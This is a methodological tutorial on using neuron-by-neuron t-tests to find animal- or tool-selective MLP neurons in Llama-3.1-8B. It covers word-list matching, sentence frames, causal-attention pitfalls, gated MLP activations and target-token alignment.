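# Finding category-selective MLP neurons in a language model with neuron-by-neuron t-tests

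## What the method looks for and the parts of the model it uses

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. They contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of small numerical elements, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Some interpretability researchers try to find out what individual neurons respond to, and a simple way is to compare two categories of words, such as animals and tools. A researcher runs sentences containing those words through the model, records how active every neuron is at the word in question, and performs a t-test on each neuron. The t-test is a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Neurons that pass it become candidate "animal neurons" or "tool neurons".

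A researcher needs many tool words and many animal words to test whether a difference in a neuron's response follows the category or just the particular words chosen. Comparing only "hammer" with "horse" can't show this, because nearly every neuron takes a slightly different value for any two words, which differ in length, frequency and much else besides their meaning. Most of the ways the method goes wrong involve mistaking a difference between particular words for a difference between categories.

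### From a word to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that for Llama 3, a family of openly downloadable models from Meta, a token covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English. A short word like "horse" may well be a single token, while "screwdriver" may be split into two or three. In either case, the researcher has to pick one token position, called the target token, at which to read the model's response to the word.

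The model turns each token into a vector, which in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is a list of 4,096 numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of 32 layers. Every layer contains two blocks: an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP (many papers say feed-forward network, FFN). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds the result on top, so that the state at token position *i* after layer *l* is

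$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{l} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{l}$$

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives this update in slightly different symbols. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Later papers trace this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Halfway through the model, the vector at "hammer" is the token's original vector plus everything that 16 layers have added.

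Attention moves information between positions, and in models like Llama it is causal. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention at a given position reads only that position and the ones before it, while the MLP processes each position independently. In "They found the hammer behind the barn", the model's state at "hammer" can depend on "They found the" but not on "behind the barn". In "Behind the barn they found the hammer", it can also depend on the barn. Test sentences that differ only after the target word give the same activation at that word, so they count as a single measurement.

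### What counts as a neuron

An MLP block does three things in a row. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix that makes it longer (the up-projection), applies a nonlinear function to each number in the longer vector separately, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to the original length (the down-projection). Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the plain version, which in the notation common for newer models reads

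$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)$$

*x* is the residual stream at one position, after a normalization step, and σ is the nonlinearity. The longer vector in the middle typically has four times as many coordinates as the residual stream, though in the 8B Llama 3 model it has 14,336, or three and a half times as many.

An MLP neuron is one coordinate of that middle vector, the one the down-projection reads. Its activation is the value it takes at one token position for one input. Writing the formula out neuron by neuron makes its role easier to see:

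$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j$$

The vector $w_j$ is a row of the up-projection and determines what the neuron responds to. The vector $v_j$ is a column of the down-projection, and the activation $a_j$ sets how much of it is added to the residual stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) also uses this description. In a made-up example, if neuron *j* has an activation of 2.0 at "hammer" and 0.1 at "horse", the block adds twenty times as much of $v_j$ at "hammer" as at "horse". Llama's MLPs are gated, so a second up-projection multiplies the first, but the neuron is still one coordinate of the down-projection's input.

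Some papers use "neuron" differently. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi apply the word to a single output dimension of any network component, so a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 33 layers with 4,096 neurons each. The model's residual stream is 4,096 dimensions wide, and the 33rd layer is presumably the initial token vectors, so these "neurons" are different from the 14,336 inside each MLP.

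In this report, a "unit" is any single coordinate that a study tests, because much of the evidence about this method comes from units that are not MLP neurons. One reason to prefer MLP neurons is that the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, which gives some basis for studying them individually. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also uses MLP neurons, because earlier studies had found meaningful, interpretable features there.

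### Separating, being selective, being used

A significant t-test supports only the claim that a neuron's average activation differs between animal words and tool words. Further evidence is needed to show that the neuron is selective for tools, or that the model uses it to process tools.

Given enough sentences, a t-test will detect differences too small to matter. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare large differences are, though it tested whether MLP neurons distinguish two senses of the same word. It used an index modelled on Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of their standard deviation, and counted the neurons that scored above 2. In the 12-layer models, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer did. The highest share in any model was 1.80%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B. Animals and tools are further apart than two senses of one word,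 so the proportions may differ for them, though a share as high as half would be surprising.

Selectivity is harder to show because each t-test compares only two categories. A neuron that is more active for tools than for animals might be just as active for furniture or vehicles. It might respond to anything inanimate, or to words that appear in instruction manuals. Ruling out these possibilities requires testing other categories and words that were not used to find the neuron. A neuron counts as category-selective here if it responds differently to one category than to others on these held-out words.

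A neuron can seem more selective than it is. Sajjad and colleagues describe a unit that looked like a "horse racing" neuron until Poerner and colleagues generated new contexts for it in 2018 and found that it responded to racing in general. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with other languages, and that 57.6% fell into a cluster shared by Chinese and Japanese. A researcher who compared Chinese only with English could not detect the overlap with Japanese.

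A neuron can also respond to something narrower than the category. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that, among neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models, the most common recognizable type fires almost only for a particular word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers. A neuron that fires strongly only for "hammer" raises the average activation for tools, even though it doesn't respond to other tools.

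In the formula above, the activation of neuron *j* determines how much of $v_j$ enters the residual stream. The effect on the model's output also depends on whether later layers respond to $v_j$ and whether other neurons add the same vector or cancel it, which can't be determined from the activations of neuron *j*. According to *CRANE* (2026), studies of language-specific neurons typically equate selective activation with functional importance, although selectivity does not guarantee that interfering with the neurons will impair the model's performance in that language. Evidence of use comes from ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero, its mean or its value on another input and measures how the model's output changes. In a 2021 survey, Sajjad and colleagues listed whether models use the knowledge encoded in their neurons among the less explored questions.

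### Where the recipe comes from

The method appears to have no single founding paper. It combines a design from brain imaging with language model researchers' practice of examining units one at a time.

The method's design is the localizer, which compares two conditions to find the parts of a brain that respond more to one of them. Vision researchers had used localizers to find areas that respond to faces, and Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, built one for language. Participants in a scanner read sentences in some blocks and strings of pronounceable nonwords in others. The researchers matched low-level properties of the sentences and nonwords so that the difference in brain response would reflect the meaning of words and sentences. They tested each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) in each participant and held the false discovery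 rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared significant, to 5%.

Testing participants individually was essential because brains differ in layout. Even the most widely shared voxels were active in only 18 of 25 people, so a given location doesn't have the same function in everyone. The problem is greater in models. Neuron 5,000 in layer 12 of one model has no counterpart at the same position in another, so researchers have to find neurons by what they do.

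Fedorenko and colleagues also set aside part of each participant's data and used it only to measure the regions that the rest of the data had picked out. They put sixteen candidate regions through this check, then through others with new participants and with spoken material, and thirteen passed. The other three still showed the difference between sentences and nonwords in the original participants' held-out data, but not when new people read the same kind of material. The localizer is still in regular use, and Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) recently presented a faster version in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*.

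The other source is older work on single units in language models, much of which Sajjad and colleagues collect. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues found units in recurrent networks, the dominant design before transformers, that stayed active inside quotation marks or brackets. Kádár and colleagues (2017) found units that responded to groups of words close to semantic categories, such as electronic goods (camera, laptop, cables) and salad ingredients. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) reported that small closed classes such as the months of the year are concentrated in few units, while open-ended classes such as nouns are spread over many, which makes a single neuron for tools seem less likely. Bau and colleagues (2019) found a unit in a translation model that was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, and they changed the tense of the translation by setting the unit's value.

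The method's calculation builds on Na and colleagues (2019), who scored a unit by subtracting its average activation over sentences without a concept from its average over sentences that contain it. Dividing that difference by its standard error gives a t statistic.

Recent papers combine the two lines of work. *Topoformer* (2025) used t-tests on single units to compare animate with inanimate sentences, including pairs that differ in one word, which is close to the animal-and-tool comparison. Its units were attention keys averaged over all the tokens of a sentence. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localizer to large language models in 2024, and *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to reasoning about other people's beliefs and to arithmetic. It tested coordinates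 of each layer's output in 16 models and found that, on the whole, switching off the selected units did no more damage than switching off random ones. This suggests that selective units are not necessarily ones the model relies on, though MLP neurons might behave differently.

### The steps and a running example

In order, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose two categories and a list of target words for each, matched on properties such as frequency and length that could produce a difference by themselves.
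2. Write frames, which are sentences with a slot that takes a word from either category, and put every target word into every frame.
3. Run the sentences through the model and record the activation of every MLP neuron in every layer at the target token.
4. Compute a t statistic for each neuron.
5. Select neurons, with a correction for the number of tests and a minimum effect size.
6. Check the selected neurons on held-out words and on other categories.
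7. Ablate them and measure what happens to the model's output.

A study can stop after step 5, and will then have a list of neurons that separate two sets of words.

The running example uses 20 animal words, such as "horse", and 20 tool words, such as "hammer". Each word goes into the same 10 frames, such as "Behind the barn they found the ___", which makes 400 sentences, 200 per category. The design is invented, and so are any activations and test results attached to it later. The example uses a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. The method needs access to the model's internals, and anyone can download this model's weights. It is far from the strongest model available, but several of the neuron studies that Feldhus and Kopf survey also use it.

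The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so the method runs 458,752 t-tests, one per neuron. Each test uses 400 activations, which makes about 184 million activations in all. The 400 activations in each test come from only 40 different words, and adding more frames would not increase the number of words.

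## Choosing the words and writing the sentences

If the tool words in the running example are longer, rarer or more often plural than the animal words, neurons that respond to length, rarity or plurals will look like tool neurons. A researcher can prevent much of this before running the model by carefully choosing the words and the sentences around them.

### Matching the word lists

Frequency is the most obvious difference. "Dog", "cat" and "horse" are much more common in ordinary text than "chisel" and "spanner". Psychologists often take frequencies from SUBTLEX-US, which counts words in American film and television subtitles. Counts from a large collection of web text, such as FineWeb-Edu, are closer to what a language model trained on. It's best to compare frequencies on a logarithmic scale, because the step from 1 to 10 occurrences per million words matters more than the step from 101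 to 110.

The words in the two lists should match in length, in both letters and tokens. The simplest rule is to keep only words that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token, though this removes many tool names and pushes both lists towards short, common words. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that a common word often has four tokens, depending on whether it starts with a capital and whether a space precedes it, and that some neurons respond differently to these variants. Every target word should therefore be in lower case with a space before it. The same paper reports neurons that respond to tokens starting with a particular letter, for 18 of the 26 letters, so the tool list should not be full of words starting with "s". Many English tool names also end in "-er" (screwdriver, grinder, stapler), and a tokenizer may split that ending off.

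Both lists should contain only nouns, but many tool names, such as "hammer", "drill", "saw" and "file", are also verbs. So are some animal names ("duck", "bear", "badger"), though probably fewer. Putting "the" before the word shows that it isn't a verb, but another noun may still follow, as in "the drill bit". *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B that are associated with the part of speech of the word the model is about to predict. Such neurons could respond differently to the two lists if tool words come before another noun more often than animal words do.

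Grammatical number is easy to overlook because "pliers", "scissors" and "tongs" are plural in form and have no everyday singular. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one MLP neuron as responding to singular nouns and third-person pronouns, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found neurons that respond to plurals. Three or four plural tool names in a list of 20 could be enough for the t-tests to select neurons like these.

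Words that also have a meaning in or close to the other category should be left out, such as "crane" (a bird and a machine) or "mouse" (an animal and a device). *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* cites an estimate that over 80% of frequent English words have several meanings, so removing every ambiguous word isn't possible. A workable compromise is to balance the categories by the number of senses each word has in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. SemCor provides 37,176 natural sentences in which human annotators marked the WordNet sense of the words.

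Concreteness is how far people can experience a word's meaning through the senses. The standard ratings come from Brysbaert and colleagues. According to *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, they cover about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions, each rated by at least 25 people on a scale from 1 to 5. "Banana" scored 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. The raters saw the words without context, which makes the ratings weaker for words with several meanings. *Beyond concreteness* notes that people agree about words at either end of the scale but disagree sharply about words like "game" and "side", so an average near the middle may not match anyone's judgment. Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (2023), in *CONcreTEXT norms*, collected ratings of English and Italian words inside sentences, which helps with such cases.

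Animals and tools are nearly all concrete, so matching them on concreteness takes little work in the running example, but it matters much more for other comparisons. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model whose units have positions on a grid, and compared its responses to nouns and verbs, with 40 words in each group. Their units were outputs of attention and MLP blocks, not MLP neurons. When the words were concrete ("goose", "knit"), units with similar preferences clustered strongly, scoring 0.80 on an index where 1 is complete clustering. With abstract words ("clue", "heal"), the index was only 0.23. A researcher who compared concrete nouns with abstract verbs could easily mistake an effect of concreteness for one of grammar.

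Each list should also cover the range of its category. If the animal list is twenty farm mammals, the tests will turn up neurons for farm mammals. Troyer and colleagues devised a scheme for grouping animals, which psychologists use to sort the answers when they ask people to name as many animals as they can. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) extended the scheme for use with language models. An animal can belong to several groups. The alligator, for example, is both a reptile and a water animal. Taking a few words from each group gives a varied list. The tool list should likewise include tools from the kitchen and the garden as well as the workshop.

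Animal and tool words cannot sensibly be matched on every property, however. People hold tools in their hands and use them for a purpose, and a list of animals that shared these properties would be very strange. The properties are part of what makes something a tool, so no word list can separate them from the category. Size is less clear-cut. Horses are bigger than hammers, but being small is not part of the meaning of "tool", and the animal list can include small animals.

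### Natural sentences, frames and minimal pairs

Natural sentences are closest to the model's training text, but their other words vary with the category. *Topoformer* took 38 animate and 38 inanimate words and had ChatGPT write a sentence of about ten words for each. The example for "gnu" describes it galloping across the savanna, and the one for "oven" mentions a warm glow and freshly baked bread. The study checked that the two sets did not differ significantly in surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds each token given the words before it. With 38 sentences per set, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation would pass that check. More importantly, matching surprisal does not remove category-related words such as "savanna" and "bread". Because *Topoformer* averaged over all the tokens, its animacy result includes responses to those words.

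Shared frames remove this problem because both categories have the same words before them, at the same positions. Both the position and the preceding word are worth controlling. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found neurons that never activate beyond the first few tokens, whatever the text, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. In one experiment, Rathi and colleagues put "the" before nouns and "to" before verbs, as in the brain study they were copying. When they left these words out, the clusters became more distinct. Comparing "an owl" with "a drill" would introduce a similar difference between animals and tools, which using "the" throughout avoids.

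Sharing sentence frames across categories makes the sentences bland, because a frame that fits both "horse" and "hammer" can't include much specific context. A neuron that responds to horses only in a passage about riding may therefore not activate.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "She sold her neighbour the pony" and "She sold her neighbour the ladder". The researcher matches the two words on frequency and length and writes a sentence that suits both. Each pair can have its own sentence, so the sentences are more natural than frames that must fit all 40 words. But good matches are hard to find, and the researcher has to drop every word that lacks one.

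Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 points of English grammar. Their units were coordinates of the residual stream. A program had generated the sentences from templates, so the selected units might have been responding to the templates. To check, they took only the grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them "ungrammatical", split this relabelled set in two and ran the search on each part. The two searches had about 1% of their units in common. With the real labels, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the point of grammar.

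*Topoformer* also used minimal pairs and found much weaker effects with them than with its natural sentences. The pairs tested whether a sentence was acceptable or grammatical, while the natural sentences tested things like animacy, so we can't tell whether the effects were weaker because the surrounding words were matched or because the pairs tested different properties.

For a first search, shared frames are the best choice, because they rule out the most alternative explanations for the least work. Natural sentences are more useful afterwards, to see whether the neurons behave the same way in ordinary text. These invented frames would suit the running example:

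- Behind the barn they found the ___
- Nobody at the auction wanted the ___
- On the last page there was a drawing of the ___
- We had to make room in the van for the ___
- He forgot to tell his sister about the ___

### Varied context has to come first

All five frames end with the target word because, with causal attention, later words cannot affect neuron activations at that word. If a researcher instead wrote ten sentences that all began with "The horse", such as "The horse ran", "The horse slept" and "The horse was old", every neuron would have the same activation at "horse" in all ten.

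If the researcher does this for all 40 words, the data file will have 400 rows but only 40 different measurements, each repeated ten times. A t-test that treats the rows as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about the square root of ten, which makes every t statistic roughly three times too large. A neuron with an unremarkable t of 1.5 would get 4.7. The researcher can't see the mistake in the output, because the averages are correct and the results look clean.

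Natural sentences have the same problem when the target word is the subject. In the sentence about the gnu on the savanna, a causal model has only processed "The gnu" when it reaches the target, so the rest of the sentence has no effect there. Sentences written for BERT-type models such as Topoformer need particular care when reused with a causal model, because BERT-type models also use the words after the target.

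The error is easy to detect by cutting off each tokenized sentence after the target token and counting the distinct sequences that remain. The running example should have 400. Comparing activations is less reliable because processing sentences in different batches can introduce tiny rounding differences between values that should be identical.

### When the context gives the category away

Moving the context to the front creates another problem. In "The farmer fed the horse", "fed" makes an animal likely before "horse" appears. If the tool sentences are like "The carpenter dropped the hammer", a neuron that responds to feeding or to farms will have a higher average activation in the animal sentences. It may respond just as strongly at the second "the", before any animal is mentioned.

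Comparing activations for the two sets of sentences one token before the target directly tests for context effects. Any neuron that already separates the sets there is responding to the context. With shared frames, no neuron can separate them, because the model's state at that point is identical for both categories.

Shared frames can still favour one category. "The farmer fed the hammer" has the same context as "The farmer fed the horse" but makes no sense, so a neuron that responds to surprising words will be more active for tools. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, measured a similar effect in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They wrote 760 pairs of sentences in which only the last noun differed, such as a baker who bakes bread or sunlight. A simple classifier, given a layer's average activation over the sentence, could tell sensible from absurd endings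 in layers 18 to 30 out of 32. It did best at layer 22, with a score of 0.72 where guessing gives 0.5. The study does not identify individual neurons, but it suggests that a frame that suits one category better could distort the comparison in much of the upper half of a model.

Surprisal can reveal frames that favor one category. The check compares the average surprisal of the animal words with that of the tool words at the slot in each frame. Rare words have higher surprisal in every frame, so a gap that is about the same across frames suggests that the word lists are the cause. A frame whose gap is far from the others' is the one to rewrite. "Behind the barn they found the ___" is worth checking because barns hold both horses and hammers, but perhaps not equally often in the training text.

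| Item | Use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody at the auction wanted the horse / hammer" | Yes | Same words before the target, and both endings make sense |
| "The horse ran" and "The horse slept" | As one sentence | The activation at "horse" is identical |
| "The farmer fed the horse" with "The carpenter dropped the hammer" | No | The context differs by category |
| "The farmer fed the horse / hammer" | No | Only the animal fits |
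| "She drew an owl / a drill" | No | The article differs |
| "Horse" as the first word of a sentence | No | Different token, unusual position |
| "crane" | No | Names a bird and a machine |
| "pliers" | No, if the other words are singular | Plural in form |

### More words or more sentences

Adding another fifty frames to a good set helps less than it seems to. If a neuron has an activation of 4.0 at "hammer" and 0 at every other word, its average over 20 tool words is 0.2, whether the researcher uses ten frames or a thousand. The extra sentences only make the estimate for that particular list more precise. If the researcher lengthens the list to 100 tools, the average falls to 0.04 and the neuron stops looking like a tool neuron.

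Adding sentence frames averages out the effects of the frames but not the peculiarities of the words. Sentences that share a word give similar activations even when the word's meaning changes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that MLP activations overlapped more for one word in two senses than for two words with the same meaning, in all nine models tested. With 400 sentences, it is therefore better to use 80 words in five frames than 40 words in ten. Some variety of frames is still necessary, because a result from a single frame may not hold in others.

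In practice, the supply of matched words limits how many each category can have. English doesn't have hundreds of common, unambiguous, singular names for tools. The held-out words for the later check have to come from the same supply, so the researcher should set them aside before looking at any activations.

### Auditing the set

The usual way to show that two lists match is to report that they don't differ significantly in frequency, length and so on. With 20 words per list this is weak evidence, because a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level in a t-test. Reporting the size of each difference is more informative.

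Small differences can also combine to predict a word's category, even when no single difference is large enough to cause concern. For example, the tool words may be slightly longer, slightly rarer and have slightly more senses than the animal words. To check for this, the researcher trains a logistic regression to predict whether each word is an animal or a tool using only its log frequency, number of letters, number of tokens, number of senses and concreteness. Testing the classifier on words left out of its training shows how well these nuisance variables predict the category.

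On well-matched lists, the classifier should be right about half the time. With only forty words the score is noisy, and guessing will usually score between 35% and 65%. Repeating the procedure with shuffled category labels gives a more exact range. If the score with the true labels is 80%, the regression's weights suggest which property is responsible, and the researcher can swap words until the score falls. Even if the score is near 50%, the lists may still differ in a property that nobody measured. A linear classifier may also miss a difference in spread, such as when one list has both very short and very long words.

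A full audit before the main run would go like this:

1. Print every target word with its tokens, and look for unexpected splits, capitals and missing spaces.
2. Tabulate the size of the difference between the lists on each property.
3. Look up each word's senses and remove any word with a meaning in the other category.
4. Run the nuisance classifier on the words.
5. Count the distinct token sequences up to and including the target.
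6. Compare the two categories one token before the target.
7. Compare the surprisal gap across frames.
8. Read all the sentences. In the running example that takes perhaps half an hour, and it catches absurd combinations that the averages hide.
9. Split the animal words at random into two groups of ten, treat them as different categories and run the whole search on them. This adapts the relabelling check by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. If it produces plenty of "selective" neurons, the peculiarities of individual words are enough to produce them, and the list is too short or the test too lenient.

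## Recording neuron activations at the target word

The researcher runs each of the 400 sentences through the model and saves one number per neuron. This takes a few minutes on a suitable graphics card. Saving the right numbers takes care, because an MLP block computes several vectors of the same length and each sentence has about ten token positions. A script that reads the wrong vector or position still runs, and its output file has the expected size and plausible values.

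### Before or after the nonlinearity

GPT-2 has the plain kind of MLP. In its smallest version, each MLP block expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 and uses GELU as the nonlinearity. Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models names the up-projection `c_fc` and the down-projection `c_proj`. The neuron activations are the 3,072 numbers after GELU, because the down-projection takes those as input. The researcher could instead record the 3,072 numbers before GELU, which are called pre-activations.

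The choice matters most for negative pre-activations. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged but maps all negative values into the range from −0.17 to 0. A hypothetical neuron with pre-activations of −3 at tool words and −2 at animal words would have values of −0.004 and −0.046 after GELU. The difference becomes about 24 times smaller. It also changes sign, because GELU reaches its minimum near −0.75 and inputs far below that give outputs closer to zero. The shrinkage won't show up in a t statistic, which is a ratio of the difference to the spread of the values, because the spread shrinks too.

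Small negative values still affect the model's output, so the script shouldn't round them up to zero. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose pre-activations have unusually irregular distributions. They chose 2% of the neurons in each layer from this group and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. This made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B much worse at predicting text, doubling their perplexity. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

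### The three vectors in a gated MLP

Llama's MLP blocks have three matrices instead of two:

$$h = \mathrm{act}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,h$$

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of the two vectors. In Llama, act is the SiLU function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which has much the same shape as GELU and never falls below about −0.28. *Prox* (2026) gives separate names to the up-projection's output, the gate after SiLU and their product. All three have 14,336 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B, so their size doesn't show which one a script has saved.

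The neuron's activation is a coordinate of the product, *h*. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it this way too: coordinate *n* of *h* is the number that multiplies neuron *n*'s own vector of output weights. The gate and the up-projection each determine only part of that number, as this invented neuron shows:

| Word | Gate before SiLU | Gate after SiLU | Up-projection | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
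| hammer | 3.0 | 2.86 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| horse | 3.0 | 2.86 | −0.70 | −2.00 |
| goat | −4.0 | −0.07 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

A researcher who recorded only the gate would see the same value at "hammer" and "horse", even though the neuron has opposite effects at the two words. A researcher who recorded only the up-projection would see the same value at "hammer" and "goat", even though the neuron does almost nothing at "goat".

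The matrix names can cause mistakes. Kong and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity follows the up-projection in GPT-2-style models but follows the gate in Llama-style models. A script that applies the nonlinearity to the recorded up-projection therefore gives correct activations for GPT-2 but meaningless ones for Llama. Some models also store the gate and up-projection as one large matrix. For these, candle-mi, an interpretability library, has a separate layout that splits the result in two. With Llama's dimensions, the unsplit vector would have 28,672 coordinates.

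Recording the input to the down-projection avoids all these difficulties, because in every layout that input is *h*.

Each coordinate of the down-projection's output, *y*, is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer, so coordinate 3,000 has no special connection to neuron 3,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, *y* has 4,096 coordinates, the same number as the residual stream, while the layer has 14,336 neurons. A script that records the output of the whole MLP block gets *y*, so it's easy to use it by mistake. Over 32 layers, the researcher would then test 131,072 residual-stream coordinates instead of 458,752 neurons.

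*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared the two choices directly in Llama 3.1 8B, looking for the smallest set of units that could account for how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of *y*. This shows that results for one kind of unit may not carry over to the other. However, the comparison used a grammar task and a different selection method, so it doesn't show that neurons separate animals from tools any better.

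### Why a negative activation does not mean "off"

In older networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, so we can naturally call the neuron off or on. A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that this happens when the gate is large and positive and the up-projection is large and negative. The block then subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. A gated neuron is "off" when its activation is close to zero, usually because the gate is closed.

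Large negative activations are common. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that most neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, were near zero, and that the large ones were negative about as often as positive.

A neuron's positive and negative activations can go with different content. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that reaches +2.76 on computer code with minus signs and comparisons, and −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817". Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" as the next token if its activation is negative. In many of their case studies, though, one sign had much larger activations than the other and was easier to interpret.

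Training determines arbitrarily which sign of a neuron's activation goes with which content. Reversing the signs of both the neuron's up-projection weights and its output vector would change the sign of its every activation but leave the model's output unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. The neuron's t statistic would also change sign, for example from 6 to −6.

In the running example, suppose that a neuron averages 0 at tool words and −1.5 at animal words. If the researcher subtracts the animal average from the tool average, the t statistic is positive, and a script that sorts neurons by t would list this one among the "tool neurons", even though it is active only at animal words. The sign of t only shows which average is higher, so the researcher needs to save both category averages and check which is further from zero.

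A neuron's activation could also be +2 for half of the tools and −2 for the other half, giving an average of zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski deal with this by treating each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. The circuit study in Llama likewise puts a plus or minus after a neuron's number, as in "L23/N8079-". Both methods need signed activations, so the script should save those and leave any decision about absolute values until the t-test.

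### Finding the target token

The script can find the target word most easily as it inserts the word into the frame. The text "Behind the barn they found the " has 31 characters, including the final space, so "horse" starts at character 31, counting from zero, and ends before character 36. Many tokenizers can report the character span of every token. The target tokens are those whose spans overlap with the word's.

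The spans only need to overlap because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 3 attach a space to the word that follows it. The token for "horse" in this sentence includes the space, so its span may start at character 30. A script that looks for a span of exactly 31 to 36 might find nothing.

Searching for the word afterwards is less reliable. In "Nobody at the auction wanted the ant", a search for "ant" finds the middle of "wanted". Searching for token numbers can also fail, because "horse" on its own and "horse" after a space have different numbers. If a natural sentence contains the target word twice, a search finds the first occurrence even when the researcher meant the second. This matters because the activations at the second occurrence can also depend on the first. It's simplest to drop sentences that repeat the target.

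#### The start-of-sequence token

Many tokenizers put a special token at the start of every text. Llama 3's does this by default. GPT-2's doesn't, but some interpretability libraries add one. If a script finds the target word's index in text tokenized without the special token, then runs the model on the same text with it, the index will be one too low. The script will then record activations at the token before the target, such as "the" instead of "horse".

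This error is easy to notice with shared frames, because all 458,752 differences between category averages are zero, apart from rounding. In natural sentences, however, the preceding words differ by category, so the script could return a long list of "selective" neurons based on activations at the wrong word.

The special token also affects the first positions, where activations can be very unusual. Shabalin and Piotrowski left out the first two positions when they compared ways of approximating MLP blocks. The running example avoids the first positions by putting several words before the target.

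#### Padding

Sentences run in the same batch must have equal length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding goes on the left, each target word moves right by the number of padding tokens added to its sentence. If it goes on the right, the indices stay the same, but a script that reads the last position will get padding for all but the longest sentences.

Right padding is safer than left padding for this method because causal attention stops later tokens from affecting the target word's activations. Left padding comes before the target, so it can change those activations unless an attention mask excludes it. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position, so a sentence that starts at position 5 gets different activations unless the script corrects the position numbers as well. Llama's attention depends on the distances between tokens, so shifting the sentence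 has little effect if the mask is correct.

For 400 short sentences, the researcher can avoid padding altogether by running them one at a time.

### Words with several tokens

If the tokenizer splits "screwdriver" into "screw" and "driver", the researcher has to decide where to read the activation. In a causal model, each position has different information:

| Where to read | What the model has processed | Main problem |
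|---|---|---|
| First token ("screw") | The frame and the start of the word | The word could still be "screw" or "screwball" |
| Last token ("driver") | The frame and the whole word | The neuron may respond to "driver" as a piece of text |
| Mean over both tokens | The whole word at one position, half of it at the other | Mixes complete and incomplete readings |
| Last token of the sentence | Everything | The neuron may respond to other words or to the end of the sentence |

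The last token of the word is the best default because it is the earliest position at which the model has processed the whole word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* also reads activations there.

Even at the last token, there is some uncertainty about where the word ends. A causal model processes "hammer" without seeing the next token, which could be "head", making the word the name of a shark instead of a tool. The model can only estimate how likely that is from the frame. Recording one token later would remove this uncertainty, but the model would then be processing a full stop or an "and", and neurons that respond to those tokens would add noise.

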